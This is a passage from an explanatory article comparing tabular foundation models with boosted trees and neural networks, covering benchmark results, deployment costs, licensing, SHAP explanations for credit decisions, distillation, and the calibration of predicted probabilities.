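| Random split | 103 | TabICLv2 | foundation model |
| Temporal split | 21 | RealMLP | ordinary network |
| Grouped split | 18 | RealMLP | ordinary network |
| 100 to 1,000 rows | 52 | TabICLv2 | foundation model |
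| 1,000 to 10,000 rows | 38 | TabPFN-2.6 | foundation model |
| 10,000 to 100,000 rows | 30 | RealMLP | ordinary network |
| More than 100,000 rows | 22 | RealMLP | ordinary network |
| Up to 100 columns | 91 | TabICLv2 | foundation model |
| More than 100 columns | 51 | RealMLP | ordinary network |
| A column with over 50 categories | 30 | CatBoost | boosted trees |

Foundation models were significantly better than all other models on half of the 142 datasets and matched the best traditional model on another 20 percent. A traditional model was clearly better on the remaining 42.

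When a foundation model isn't the most accurate, a tuned neural network usually is. Boosted trees came first only on tables that have columns with many categories, which CatBoost handles especially well. Averaged over all 142 datasets, the normalized error after tuning and ensembling was 0.121 for RealMLP, a neural network, 0.167 for CatBoost, 0.176 for LightGBM and 0.224 for XGBoost. With default settings, CatBoost was the best of the traditional models at 0.204, compared with 0.271 for RealMLP.

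The result for grouped splits is the least certain. In pairwise tests among all 27 versions of the models, only 5 percent of the differences on grouped splits were statistically significant, compared with 75 percent on random splits. RealMLP's first place on grouped splits is therefore weak evidence that it is more accurate than the boosted trees. The team's method of preparing grouped data also put the foundation model TabPFN-2.6 at a disadvantage, since it improved substantially when they left that step out.

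### Missing runs and overlapping causes

The ranking over all the datasets penalizes two foundation models, TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT. The team did not run them on the 22 datasets with more than 100,000 training rows, and instead filled in the score of a default random forest, a much weaker model. This lowers their averages in every part of the benchmark that contains large tables.

Every foundation model ran on the 120 datasets with up to 100,000 rows, and there the gap to the traditional models closed in several parts of the benchmark. For the 22 larger datasets, the team dropped the two models with missing runs and added TabPFN-3. TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 both completed these datasets but fell far behind the tuned traditional models, so filled-in scores don't explain their weakness above 100,000 rows.

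Large tables also explain much of foundation models' apparent weakness on temporal data. About 12 of the 21 temporal datasets have more than 100,000 rows, compared with about 10 of the other 121. *Beyond IID* fits a linear model that predicts the rank of the best foundation model on each dataset, with TabPFN-3 among the candidates, from the type of split, the number of rows and columns, and the types of feature. Only grouped splits and having more than 100,000 training rows had a significant effect, and both made the rank worse. Temporal splits, large numbers of columns and columns with many categories had no significant effect after controlling for size.

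That does not show that they have no effect. Only about nine of the temporal datasets have up to 100,000 rows, which is too few to reveal a small disadvantage. The effect of the number of columns is even harder to separate from that of the number of rows, because the percentages in the paper imply that about 18 of the 22 large datasets have more than 100 columns.

### Two results that disagree above 100,000 rows

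The TabPFN-3 report claims the opposite for large tables. According to Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, their model outperforms boosted trees tuned for eight hours on tables of up to a million training rows and 200 features. Their tests and those of BeyondArena differ in several ways:

| | TabPFN-3 report | BeyondArena, large tables |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 13 | 22 |
| Training rows | 100,000 to 1 million | 100,000 to 1 million |
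| Columns | fewer than 200 | no such limit; about 18 datasets have over 100 |
| Splits | 9 random, 4 temporal | about 12 temporal, the rest random or grouped |
| Tuning of the trees | eight hours | 25 random settings, with a four-hour limit on cross-validation, then ensembling |
| Result for TabPFN-3 | best average rank | far behind |

In the TabPFN-3 report, the model's lead over well-tuned XGBoost and CatBoost is small and compatible with a tie. On the nine classification datasets, TabPFN-3 had the best average rank, 2.11. It was significantly better than tuned LightGBM and all the trees with default settings, but its lead over tuned XGBoost and CatBoost was not statistically significant. On the four datasets with numerical targets, its lead over all three tuned libraries was not significant.

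The choice of datasets probably explains part of the remaining disagreement. Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues selected the kind of tables they had designed the model for, and left out those with 200 or more features because of the compression bottleneck. In BeyondArena, most of the large tables have many columns, and about 13 of the 22 have a column with over 50 categories. If TabPFN-3 does badly only when a table has many rows and many columns, BeyondArena's linear analysis would attribute most of the poor performance to the rows, because only about four of the large tables have few columns. Nobody has tested this by running the same model and the same tuned trees on large tables while varying only the number of columns.

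Differences in tuning are a less likely explanation. One study limits the hours spent on tuning and the other limits the number of settings tried, so it is hard to say which tuned the trees more. But the traditional models won by a wide margin in BeyondArena with only 25 settings each, and a larger search would more likely have helped than hurt them.

Lennart Purucker and Frank Hutter co-wrote both papers, and four members of the BeyondArena team are affiliated with Prior Labs. The team also includes developers of TabICLv2 and RealMLP. BeyondArena's finding that TabPFN-3 falls far behind on large tables is more credible because it runs against the interests of several people who published it. TabPFN-3's developers chose the 13 datasets in their report. They also tested it on 14 large datasets from TALENT, where it again had the best average rank, but they compared it with results that TALENT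 had already published.

There is little evidence about how accurate foundation models are on tables with more than a million rows. Prior Labs' *Introducing Scaling Mode for TabPFN* describes a way to run TabPFN-2.5 on up to 10 million rows. In the company's internal tests on its own collection of datasets, accuracy kept improving as the number of rows grew.

### Which family for which table?

Taken together, these comparisons favor different families depending on the size of the table and how the model will be used:

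| Table and split | Most accurate on current evidence | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 rows, random split | foundation models | the best one changes every few months |
| 10,000 to 100,000 rows, random split | foundation models | few datasets, and smaller differences in error |
| Over 100,000 rows, under 200 features, random split | TabPFN-3 about level with tuned XGBoost and CatBoost | nine datasets, chosen by TabPFN-3's makers |
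| Over 100,000 rows and many columns | tuned neural networks, then boosted trees | rows and columns are hard to separate |
| Up to 100,000 rows, temporal split | no clear winner | about nine datasets |
| Grouped split | tuned neural networks and boosted trees | 18 datasets, few significant differences |

RealMLP came first on BeyondArena's 30 datasets with 10,000 to 100,000 rows. This is consistent with the second row of the table because those datasets include all three kinds of split. On TabArena's 15 datasets of that size, all with random splits, TabPFN-3 is 190 points ahead of RealMLP.

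The case that boosted trees are the most accurate models is strongest for tables with columns that contain many categories, such as shop or product codes. Tuned CatBoost ranked first on the 30 such datasets in BeyondArena. However, about 13 of them also have more than 100,000 rows, and after the analysis accounted for size, such columns no longer put the foundation models at a significant disadvantage.

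## Why do practitioners keep using them?

Boosted trees became well known through public competitions. Kaggle, a prediction-contest website, published 29 winning solutions on its blog in 2015, and Chen and Guestrin counted 17 that used XGBoost. Eight of the 17 used only XGBoost, and most of the rest combined it with neural networks. Deep neural networks, the next most popular method, were used in 11 of the 29. That same year, every top-ten team in KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest, used XGBoost. Companies were also using boosted trees to predict clicks on ads.

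Surveys of data scientists show steady use. In October 2020, Kaggle surveyed over 20,000 data professionals, and 29 percent said they regularly used gradient boosting, according to the blog Business Over Broadway. It ranked fourth, behind linear or logistic regression (59 percent), decision trees or random forests (49 percent) and a type of neural network used mainly for images (33 percent). JetBrains' *Python Developers Survey 2024 Results* covers more than 30,000 Python users, 38 percent of whom train or run machine-learning models. Of these, 23 percent used XGBoost in late 2024, compared with 22 percent a year earlier.

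*The State of Production ML in 2025* (2025) asked 135 practitioners for their main library. XGBoost got 12 percent of the answers, and CatBoost and LightGBM got 4 percent each. These figures probably understate the use of boosted trees, because scikit-learn, which got 33 percent, also includes them, and only 44 percent of respondents work with tabular data.

The European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) held workshops with 13 banks from nine countries. Ten of the banks used AI for credit scoring and ten used it for fraud detection. The ECB reported that they mainly used models based on decision trees for both tasks, a category that may include random forests as well as gradient-boosted trees. It warned against generalizing from so small a sample.

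The newsletter Turing Post analyzed over 5,000 articles published in Nature-family journals between January and September 2025. Boosted trees, random forests and other traditional methods together accounted for 77 percent of the machine learning uses in those articles. This figure does not give a separate share for boosted trees.

These surveys show that trees were still widely used in 2025, when foundation models already led on small tables. None of the surveys covers 2026, so they can't show whether the newest foundation models have begun to replace trees at work.

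### Training is cheap until you tune

Boosted trees train on an ordinary processor, and they train quickly with default settings. Codesota's copy of the TabArena leaderboard lists 7 seconds per 1,000 training rows for CatBoost with default settings. With tuning and ensembling, CatBoost takes 1,658 seconds and LightGBM takes 417. At those rates, CatBoost would take about 70 seconds to train on a table of 10,000 rows with default settings, and more than four and a half hours with tuning and ensembling.

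A foundation model needs no tuning to do well, so either it or a boosted-tree model can take less computation to train. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) ranked 21 models by processor time on TabArena's yes-or-no tasks, with 1 for the least. In training, TabPFN v2 had an average rank of 7.5, TabICL 9.1 and CatBoost 16.5. In prediction, CatBoost averaged 8.2, TabICL 20.3 and TabPFN 20.7. The ranking excludes processor time spent on pretraining, and the study used TabPFN settings that move work from training to prediction.

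### Prediction time and memory

A boosted model with 500 trees of depth 6 needs at most 3,000 comparisons and 500 additions to make a prediction. It has at most 63,500 nodes, which take up about 2 MB at 30 bytes each. These limits don't depend on how many rows the model was trained on.

A foundation model predicts from the training table itself. The model in *TabPFN-2.5* processes the whole table again at each prediction call unless the user turns on an experimental cache. For classification, the cache takes about 6.1 KB of GPU memory and 48.8 KB of main memory per cell of the training table, so a table with 10,000 rows and 100 columns would need about 6 GB on the GPU and 49 GB in main memory. The developers recommend a data-center GPU and consider CPUs suitable only for small tables.

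*Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) measured prediction times on 153 classification datasets, with the boosted trees running on a single processor core and the foundation models on a powerful GPU.

| Model | Hardware | Prediction time (ms) | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | one CPU core | 1.2 | 0.876 |
| LightGBM | one CPU core | 1.4 | 0.872 |
| XGBoost | one CPU core | 3.8 | 0.872 |
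| TabICLv2 | GPU | 151 | 0.908 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | GPU | 327 | 0.902 |
| LimiX | GPU | 448 | 0.900 |

The fastest foundation model took about 126 times as long as CatBoost. Tanna and colleagues cite fraud scoring as a task that needs an answer in under 2 milliseconds, which rules out all three foundation models. The gap would be smaller for a service that can answer requests in batches.

Many jobs don't need an immediate answer. In *The State of Production ML in 2025*, 43 percent of respondents said that fewer than one in ten of their models make predictions in real time. A bank that scores its customers overnight could accept 151 milliseconds per batch, although it would still have to pay for the GPU.

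The memory advantage also depends on the library. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's test, LightGBM, random forests and TabPFN had the highest peak memory use at prediction time. But memory use grew faster with dataset size for the two foundation models than for any other model.

### Preparation, tools and licenses

Trees need little data preparation, but this was a bigger advantage over the neural networks of 2022 than it is over current foundation models. TabPFN, one of these models, has handled categorical features, missing values and outliers since version 2.

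Existing systems are a stronger reason to keep trees. A company that has spent years building checks, monitoring and approval procedures around XGBoost has to redo part of that work to switch to a different kind of model. *TabPFN-2.5* describes a way to convert its model into trees for companies where speed, interpretability or regulation makes switching difficult.

Licenses can rule out a model. The main boosted-tree libraries have permissive open-source licenses that allow commercial use. The public license for TabPFN-2.5 allows research and internal testing but forbids commercial or production use of the model and its outputs, including for internal business decisions. Companies can buy a commercial license or pay for the cloud service. Not every foundation model has this restriction, and TabICLv2's developers describe their model as open.

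### Custom losses and monotonic constraints

XGBoost accepts any loss for which the user can supply the first derivative g and the second derivative h, so a company can train directly on its own costs. Suppose a shop loses three times as much from ordering too little as from ordering too much, so it triples the squared error when the forecast is too low. Two products in one leaf have a current forecast of 100 units, but one sells 110 and the other 90. The first has g = 3 × (100 − 110) = −30 and h = 3, and the second has g = +10 and h = 1. Without penalties, the leaf weight is 20/4 = 5, so the new forecast is 105, whereas ordinary squared error would have left it at 100.

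Users have to train a foundation model further to make it minimize a different loss, but they can adjust its output without doing so. TabPFN-2.5, for example, can tune the probability threshold for classifying a case as positive.

A monotonic constraint allows the prediction to move in only one direction as a feature rises. A lender might require that the predicted risk of default never falls when the number of missed payments goes up and everything else stays the same. Without the constraint, a few borrowers who missed four payments but happened to repay could lead the model to predict a lower risk for four missed payments than for three.

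XGBoost enforces a monotonic constraint while it grows each tree. If a feature has an increasing constraint, XGBoost rejects any split on it whose right leaf would have a lower weight than its left leaf. It also limits the leaves that grow from later splits so that they can't undo this order. If the two leaves have weights of 0.2 and 0.6, every leaf that later grows on the left must stay at or below the midpoint, 0.4, and every leaf on the right must stay at or above it. As the feature increases and the others stay fixed, no tree's output decreases, so the sum of the trees doesn't either. The constraint can reduce noise when the assumption is correct, but it lowers accuracy when the real relation goes the other way for some cases.

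### What SHAP values add up to

A sum of several hundred trees is too large to read, so users often explain single predictions with SHAP values. Each feature gets a value, and the values add up exactly to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. The two-tree model from the first section predicts €920 for flat 2, and its average prediction for the five flats is €900. The SHAP values are −€100 for floor area and +€120 for district.

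The division is less obvious when features interact. Suppose a model adds €300 only for flats that are both large and central, and that half of all flats are large and half are central, independently. The average premium is then €75. For a large central flat, learning the size first raises the expected premium from €75 to €150, and learning the district then raises it to €300, so size gets €75 and district gets €150. If the district comes first, the two amounts swap. SHAP averages over all the orders, so each feature gets €112.50, and these two amounts plus the average of €75 make €300.

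Exact SHAP values are hard to calculate for most models because the calculation involves every combination of known and unknown features, and 30 features have over a billion combinations. The TreeSHAP algorithm calculates them exactly for trees by working through the leaves, and the number of steps is proportional to trees × leaves × depth². For 500 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, that product is about 1.2 million. SHAP values are available for TabPFN too, but calculating exact values this quickly is a particular strength of trees.

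The values are exact only for the fitted model and for one chosen way of averaging over the unknown features. For yes-or-no targets, they usually add up on the log-odds scale, and averaging log-odds gives a different result from averaging probabilities. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of two equally likely cases with log-odds of 0 and 4. The average log-odds are 2, but the log-odds of the average probability are only 1.05.

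### Reasons for refusing a loan

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders that refuse an application to give specific reasons or tell the applicant they have the right to ask for them. The reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored. An additive split helps because it can show which features account for the gap between the applicant's score and a passing one. Suppose the gap is 0.6 on the log-odds scale. The split might assign +0.5 to missed payments, +0.3 to heavy use of available credit and −0.2 to a long credit history, and the lender would report the first two.

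The main reason identified for a credit denial can depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Regulation B's official interpretations mention comparisons with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and with all applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The delinquency contributed most when they compared this applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. Revolving credit use contributed most when they used passing applicants with more similar payment histories, who used 27 percent of their credit on average. The applicant and the model were the same in both comparisons, so a lender needs to choose the comparison group before it sees which reason ranks first.

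Features that depend on each other cause another problem. Credit utilization is the balance divided by the limit, so replacing only one of these three columns creates a record that no applicant could have. Sudjianto and Burakov treat the three as one block.

SHAP values also don't measure how much evidence a fact provides about default. Sudjianto and Burakov propose measuring this by comparing the odds of default with and without knowing the fact, given the rest of the record. If the risk is 10 percent without information on revolving credit and 20 percent with it, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25. If payment history already reflects the same financial stress, credit utilization may add little evidence, even when it accounts for a large part of the score gap.

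Neither measure is causal. A large SHAP value for utilization means that the model used utilization to raise the score. Paying off a card wouldn't necessarily make the applicant less likely to default, since a lost job may have caused both the debt and the risk.

### Turning a foundation model into trees

Distillation trains a small, fast model to imitate a larger one. It could give users some of a foundation model's accuracy while they keep the speed and tools of boosted trees. *TabPFN-2.5* introduced a proprietary engine that converts the model into a tree ensemble or a small neural network for a given training table. On the developer's internal collection of datasets with up to 10,000 rows, both versions outperformed tuned boosted trees.

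Tanna and colleagues published the code for their method, which trains XGBoost on a mix of real outcomes and a foundation model's predictions. They split the training rows into five parts and use the foundation model to predict the outcomes in each part, with only the other four parts as its input. Without the split, the correct answers would be in the model's input and it would give more than 99.9 percent probability to the true class, so its predictions would contain nothing new.

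An XGBoost model distilled from TabICLv2 had a mean AUC of 0.882 and took 1.9 milliseconds on one core, about 79 times as fast as its teacher. Ordinary XGBoost had a mean AUC of 0.872 and TabICLv2 had 0.908, so distillation closed a little over a quarter of the gap. Tanna and colleagues report that the distilled model kept 96.5 percent of the AUC of the best teacher on each dataset, but ordinary XGBoost already had most of that AUC.

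The distilled model beat CatBoost on 51 percent of the datasets, by an average of 0.021 where it won, and trailed by an average of 0.010 where it lost. *Pocket Foundation Models* calls this CatBoost baseline "tuned", but every boosted-tree baseline used 300 trees and a depth of 6, without tuning for each dataset. Such tuning could well erase the distilled model's average lead of 0.006. CatBoost was also faster, at 1.2 milliseconds.

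Nearly all the benefit came on tables with few features. The average gain over CatBoost was 0.011 on tables with 21 features or fewer and 0.001 on tables with more. On a dataset of internet ads with 1,558 features, CatBoost scored 0.978, the teacher 0.972 and the distilled model 0.950. Each result comes from a single run, and all the tests used random splits.

Distillation worked better with trees than with small neural networks. A network distilled from the same teacher reached only 0.842, well below the 0.876 of ordinary CatBoost. This is some evidence that trees could remain in use for making predictions even when another model has done part of the learning. However, the TabPFN-2.5 license forbids commercial use of both the model and anything derived from it, including distilled trees.

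## Are the predicted probabilities calibrated?

Many of the comparisons above rely on AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks cases. A lender that sets interest rates from predicted default risk also needs the probabilities to be right. If a model gives 1,000 borrowers a risk of 0.2 and 350 of them default, the lender loses money however good the ranking is. Boosted trees' reputation for poor probabilities goes back to tests of AdaBoost. Current libraries use a different loss, and how good their probabilities are depends heavily on the settings.

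### Calibration and refinement

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80 percent of the cases it gives 0.8 are positive. A calibrated model is not necessarily useful. Suppose 30 of 100 patients have a disease, 5 of the 50 younger ones and 25 of the 50 older ones. A model that gives every patient 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help in deciding whom to treat because it ignores the difference in risk between the age groups.

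The constant model lacks refinement, the ability to separate cases. The Brier score is exactly the sum of calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a prediction and the observed frequency of the outcome among the cases that received that prediction. Refinement error is the average of r(1 − r), where r is that observed frequency.

| Model | Younger patients | Older patients | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
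|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Uses age, calibrated | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Uses age, too extreme | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.048 | 0.170 | 0.218 |

The two models that use age rank the patients identically, so they have the same AUC. But the one with extreme probabilities has a worse Brier score than the constant model.

Log-loss splits in the same way. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues proved in *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) that refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible correction of a model's scores, and calibration error is the loss that the correction removes. In the table, replacing the third model's scores of 0.02 and 0.8 with 0.1 and 0.5 would turn it into the second model. No correction could do that for the constant model, because it gives every patient the same score.

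### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram groups test cases into bins, often ten, by predicted probability and plots each bin's average prediction against its share of positive cases. The points for a calibrated model lie near the diagonal.

The calibration slope and intercept come from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the model's log-odds. A calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Suppose a model gives log-odds of 2 and −2 (probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12) where the correct values are 1 and −1 (0.73 and 0.27). Its slope is 0.5, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. An intercept below 0, with the slope fixed at 1, means the predictions are too high overall.

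Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the reliability diagram to one number. It is the average gap between the mean prediction and the share of positives in a bin, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. It can be misleading in several ways:

- Errors within a bin can cancel out. If cases given 0.42 are positive 48 percent of the time, and equally many cases given 0.48 are positive 42 percent of the time, a bin from 0.4 to 0.5 shows no error.
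- Chance creates errors where there are none. Among 100 cases with a true probability of 0.5, the share of positives typically misses 50 percent by about 4 points. ECE ignores the direction of each miss, so these misses add up across bins.
- Using more bins reduces the cancelling but leaves fewer cases in each, which increases the noise. Two researchers can therefore get different values for the same model.
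- A constant prediction scores very well. Manokhin and Grønhaug ranked their 21 classifiers on a modified version of ECE, and the best average rank, 3.16, went to the model that always predicts the share of positives.

Log-loss and the Brier score avoid the last problem because, on average, the true probabilities give the lowest possible score. But both mix calibration with refinement. Spiegelhalter's Z isolates calibration by comparing the Brier score with the value it would be expected to have if every probability were correct:

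Z = Σ (y − p)(1 − 2p) / √( Σ (1 − 2p)² p(1 − p) )

For a calibrated model, Z falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95 percent of the time. Z measures the strength of the evidence for miscalibration, which depends on the size of the test set. If a model gives 1,000 cases a probability of 0.2 and 21 percent are positive, Z is 0.8. With 10,000 cases and the same one-point error, Z is 2.5.

### Where the bad reputation comes from

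In *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012, first presented in 2005), Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested AdaBoost on eight yes-or-no problems. They used the weighted share of trees that voted "positive" as the predicted probability. After 1,024 rounds, the predictions on seven of the problems did not come near 0 or 1. The reliability diagrams were S-shaped, so cases with a vote share of 0.8 were positive more than 80 percent of the time, and cases with a share of 0.2 were positive less than 20 percent of the time.

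AdaBoost distorts predicted probabilities because of how it reweights the training rows. Later trees concentrate on the hard cases near the border between the classes. Easy cases carry little weight, so a tree can misclassify them with little penalty, and each wrong vote pulls their predicted probability towards 0.5. The distortion grew with more rounds.

AdaBoost lowers an exponential loss, e^(−yF), where y is +1 or −1 and F is the sum of the weighted votes. For a case that is positive with probability P, the expected loss is P·e^(−F) + (1 − P)·e^F, which is lowest when F is half the log-odds, ½ ln(P/(1 − P)). The probability that matches a given F is therefore 1/(1 + e^(−2F)), not the vote share.

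The two conversions can give very different probabilities. Suppose 100 trees each have a vote worth 0.1, and 70 of them vote "positive". The vote share is 0.7, but F is 7 − 3 = 4, so the formula gives 0.9997.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared both conversions with a version of boosting that minimizes log-loss directly and with a correction fitted to held-out predictions. They did this for both one-split and full-size trees.

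| Source of the probabilities | Log-loss, one-split trees | Log-loss, full-size trees |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 0.607 | 0.484 |
| Formula | 0.469 | 0.560 |
| Boosting on log-loss | 0.491 | 0.499 |
| Share of votes, corrected on held-out data | 0.464 | 0.380 |

The formula and boosting on log-loss both removed most of the distortion with one-split trees. Both failed with full-size trees because these can separate the training classes perfectly, so the scores keep growing and the probabilities go to 0 or 1. The paper documents both vote shares that are too cautious and log-loss scores that are too extreme.

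XGBoost's classifier minimizes log-loss by default, so there is no obvious way for the first fault to arise. Each row's gradient is the prediction minus the outcome, so the gradients in a leaf sum to zero when the average prediction there equals the share of positives. Training therefore moves the model towards calibration on the training rows, leaf by leaf, and easy cases continue to influence it until their predictions are nearly right.

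Overconfidence is still possible, but the 2005 experiment is a poor guide to how much to expect. It restrained boosting only by varying the number of rounds, whereas XGBoost by default also limits tree depth, shrinks each step and penalizes large leaf weights. Even so, *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites 2005 work by the same pair for the claim that gradient-boosted trees tend to be miscalibrated.

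### Too many rounds

Even after the trees put every training row on the correct side of 0.5, pushing the predictions closer to 0 or 1 still lowers the training loss. For example, if a model gives every training row log-odds of 2 or −2 with the correct sign, its training log-loss is 0.127, and doubling the log-odds cuts it to 0.018. If only 85 percent of new cases get the correct sign, the same doubling raises their log-loss from 0.427 to 0.618. Log-odds of about ±1.7 would minimize the loss on new cases, which corresponds to a probability of 0.85 for the predicted class.

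Early stopping on log-loss limits this damage. But Berta and colleagues argue that it stops at a compromise, because calibration and refinement are at their best at different points in training. An invented example shows the problem:

| Rounds | Calibration error | Refinement error | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.320 | 0.324 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.308 | 0.318 |
| 400 | 0.030 | 0.300 | 0.330 |

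Early stopping would choose 200 rounds, where a perfect correction would leave a loss of 0.308, but the same correction after 400 rounds would leave 0.300. Berta and colleagues therefore propose fitting a simple correction to the validation predictions at regular points in training and keeping the model with the lowest corrected loss. In Friedman's simulation, the error rate kept falling long after log-loss had reached its best value, which fits their argument.

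They also studied penalized logistic regression on idealized data, where they could calculate both calibration error and refinement error. The two were lowest at different penalty strengths. Calibration error usually reached its minimum first during training when most features were about equally informative, but refinement error usually reached its minimum first when a few good features were hidden among many poor ones.

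The tests on real tables ran XGBoost and two neural networks on 196 classification datasets, with 30 random settings for each model. Choosing the stopping point and settings by corrected loss gave a lower final log-loss on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 rows. Results on smaller datasets were noisy, and even at 10,000 rows the validation set had only 1,600. Both methods in the comparison applied the correction at the end. Training past the log-loss minimum without the correction will give worse probabilities.

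### Tuning for AUC

Because AUC doesn't depend on the size of the scores, a search that maximizes it can choose an overconfident model. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues (2024) compared tuning targets in *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough*. They generated outcomes from known probabilities so that they could compare each prediction with the true probability. They began with single decision trees trained on 10,000 rows and averaged the results over 100 runs.

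| Tree | Leaves | AUC | Calibration error | Squared error against the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 5 | 0.720 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Chosen for AUC | 33 | 0.750 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| Chosen to match the spread of true probabilities | 97 | 0.741 | 0.029 | 0.008 |
| Largest | 1,999 | 0.629 | 0.289 | 0.134 |

The calibration error here is the average gap between the predictions and a smoothed reliability curve. The five-leaf tree had the lowest calibration error, but the squared error of its probabilities against the true ones was about three times that of the tree chosen for AUC. It could give only five different probabilities, each roughly right on average for a group whose true probabilities varied widely.

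Fernandes Machado and colleagues recommend choosing settings so that the distribution of predicted probabilities matches that of the true ones, but their own results make this doubtful as a general rule. The tree chosen this way had twice the squared error of the tree chosen for AUC, since a model can have the right distribution of probabilities and still assign them to the wrong cases. Outside a simulation, the true distribution is also unknown and must be assumed.

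For XGBoost, they varied the depth and the number of rounds. Calibration hardly changed whether they chose the settings by AUC or by matching the distribution. In a scenario with two useful features, the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of XGBoost's probabilities with the matched settings was only 1 or 2 percent wider than the true range, even after they added 100 columns of noise. Random forests, also with matched settings, gave a range 39 percent too narrow with 100 noise columns.

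A larger test on real data also suggests that tuning for AUC often does little harm. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) tested methods of correcting the predicted probabilities of eight kinds of model, including all three boosted-tree libraries, on 104 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The models' settings were chosen by AUC, yet no correction method consistently beat leaving the probabilities alone. That result pools all eight kinds of model, so one library could still do worse than the rest. Tuning on log-loss avoids this risk and takes no more computation.

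### Class weights

When positive cases are rare, many users give them extra weight in training, which XGBoost controls with the scale_pos_weight setting. A common choice is the ratio of negative to positive cases. The extra weight distorts the probabilities by a predictable amount.

Take 1,000 similar cases, of which 50 are positive, so the true probability is 0.05. With a weight of 19, the 50 positives count as 950, the same as the 950 negatives. The weighted log-loss is therefore lowest at a prediction of 0.5. In general, a true probability p and a weight w lead the model to learn

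q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

and solving for p gives the correction:

p = q / (q + w(1 − q))

With w = 19, a weighted prediction of q = 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 9.5) = 0.05, and a weighted prediction of 0.9 corresponds to 0.32.

The weight multiplies the odds of every case by 19, which doesn't change the ranking of cases. A threshold of 0.5 on the weighted model is therefore equivalent to a threshold of 0.05 on an unweighted one. Lowering the threshold on an unweighted model catches more positives and leaves the probabilities intact. Keeping only one in 19 negative rows multiplies the odds by the same factor, and the same formula corrects the probabilities.

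The formula is exact only if the model has learned the weighted probabilities exactly. Weighting also multiplies the Hessians of the positive rows, so the penalty on leaf weights and the minimum Hessian sum restrain leaves containing those rows less, and the trees change. The formula doesn't correct errors from overfitting either.

*CredWise* (2026) describes an XGBoost model that predicts loan defaults. It was trained on data from 2007 to 2016 with extra weight on defaults, and data from 2017 was used for early stopping. Its best validation log-loss was 0.634, not far below the 0.693 of a model that gives every case a probability of 0.5. This is what one would expect if the weights had inflated most of the predictions. The developers corrected the probabilities before using them and classified applicants as likely defaulters if their corrected probability was at least 0.23.

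### What recent tests found

Manokhin and Grønhaug tested their 21 classifiers on 30 yes-or-no tasks from TabArena, using five-fold cross-validation. They left the models untuned and coded categories as whole numbers. On log-loss, before any correction, the foundation model TabICL had the best average rank (2.52), followed by CatBoost (3.79). TabPFN v2 and the explainable boosting machine, a boosted model built to be easy to read, were close behind CatBoost. XGBoost and LightGBM were more than two ranks further back. TabICL and CatBoost were also the top two on the Brier score.

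Those ranks combine calibration with refinement. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) separates the two, using as many classifiers (21) and combinations of dataset and fold (150) as the earlier study.

| Library | Average rank on AUC | Average size of Z | Significantly miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 4.4 | 1.88 | 40% of folds |
| LightGBM | 6.9 | 5.61 | 81% |
| XGBoost | 9.1 | 8.70 | 97% |

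A calibrated model would show significant miscalibration in about 5 percent of folds, and even CatBoost did so far more often than that. The differences between the libraries are too large to be chance. But Z grows with the size of the test set, so a value of 8.70 doesn't show whether XGBoost's probabilities were wrong by one percentage point or ten.

XGBoost was much better calibrated in two other studies. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) reports ECEs of 0.022 and 0.024 for uncorrected XGBoost in its two test conditions, and the corrections tested did not improve on these values.

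Sudjianto and Burakov trained XGBoost credit models with a depth of 4, a learning rate of 0.05 and early stopping. On five simulated datasets with 100,000 training records each, the calibration slopes before correction were between 1.00 and 1.02. On 9,443 real home-equity credit records, split at random ten times, they ranged from 0.91 to 1.08. This wider range looks more like sampling noise than consistent overconfidence, because the slopes fell on both sides of 1 and the test sets had only about 1,400 records each.

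ECE can reveal little about calibration on such small test sets. After a correction, the credit model's ECE with ten bins was between 0.021 and 0.047, but a perfectly calibrated model would typically get about 0.03 on that many records by chance.

Predictions that were well calibrated overall still had sizable errors for individual applicants. In the simulations, where the true risk was known, the typical error in the predicted log-odds was 0.20 to 0.23. For an applicant with a true risk of 10 percent, an error of 0.2 means a prediction of about 8 or 12 percent.

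The default settings probably explain much of XGBoost's poor showing in the 21-classifier tests. Its default learning rate is six times the rate in the credit models, and early stopping is off by default. When Sudjianto and Burakov gave XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost the same depth, learning rate and stopping rule, their AUCs were nearly identical. Using corrected probabilities, they also measured each library's error in estimating how much one group of features changed an applicant's log-odds. The typical errors were 0.12 to 0.16 for CatBoost, 0.15 to 0.21 for XGBoost and 0.17 to 0.21 for LightGBM.

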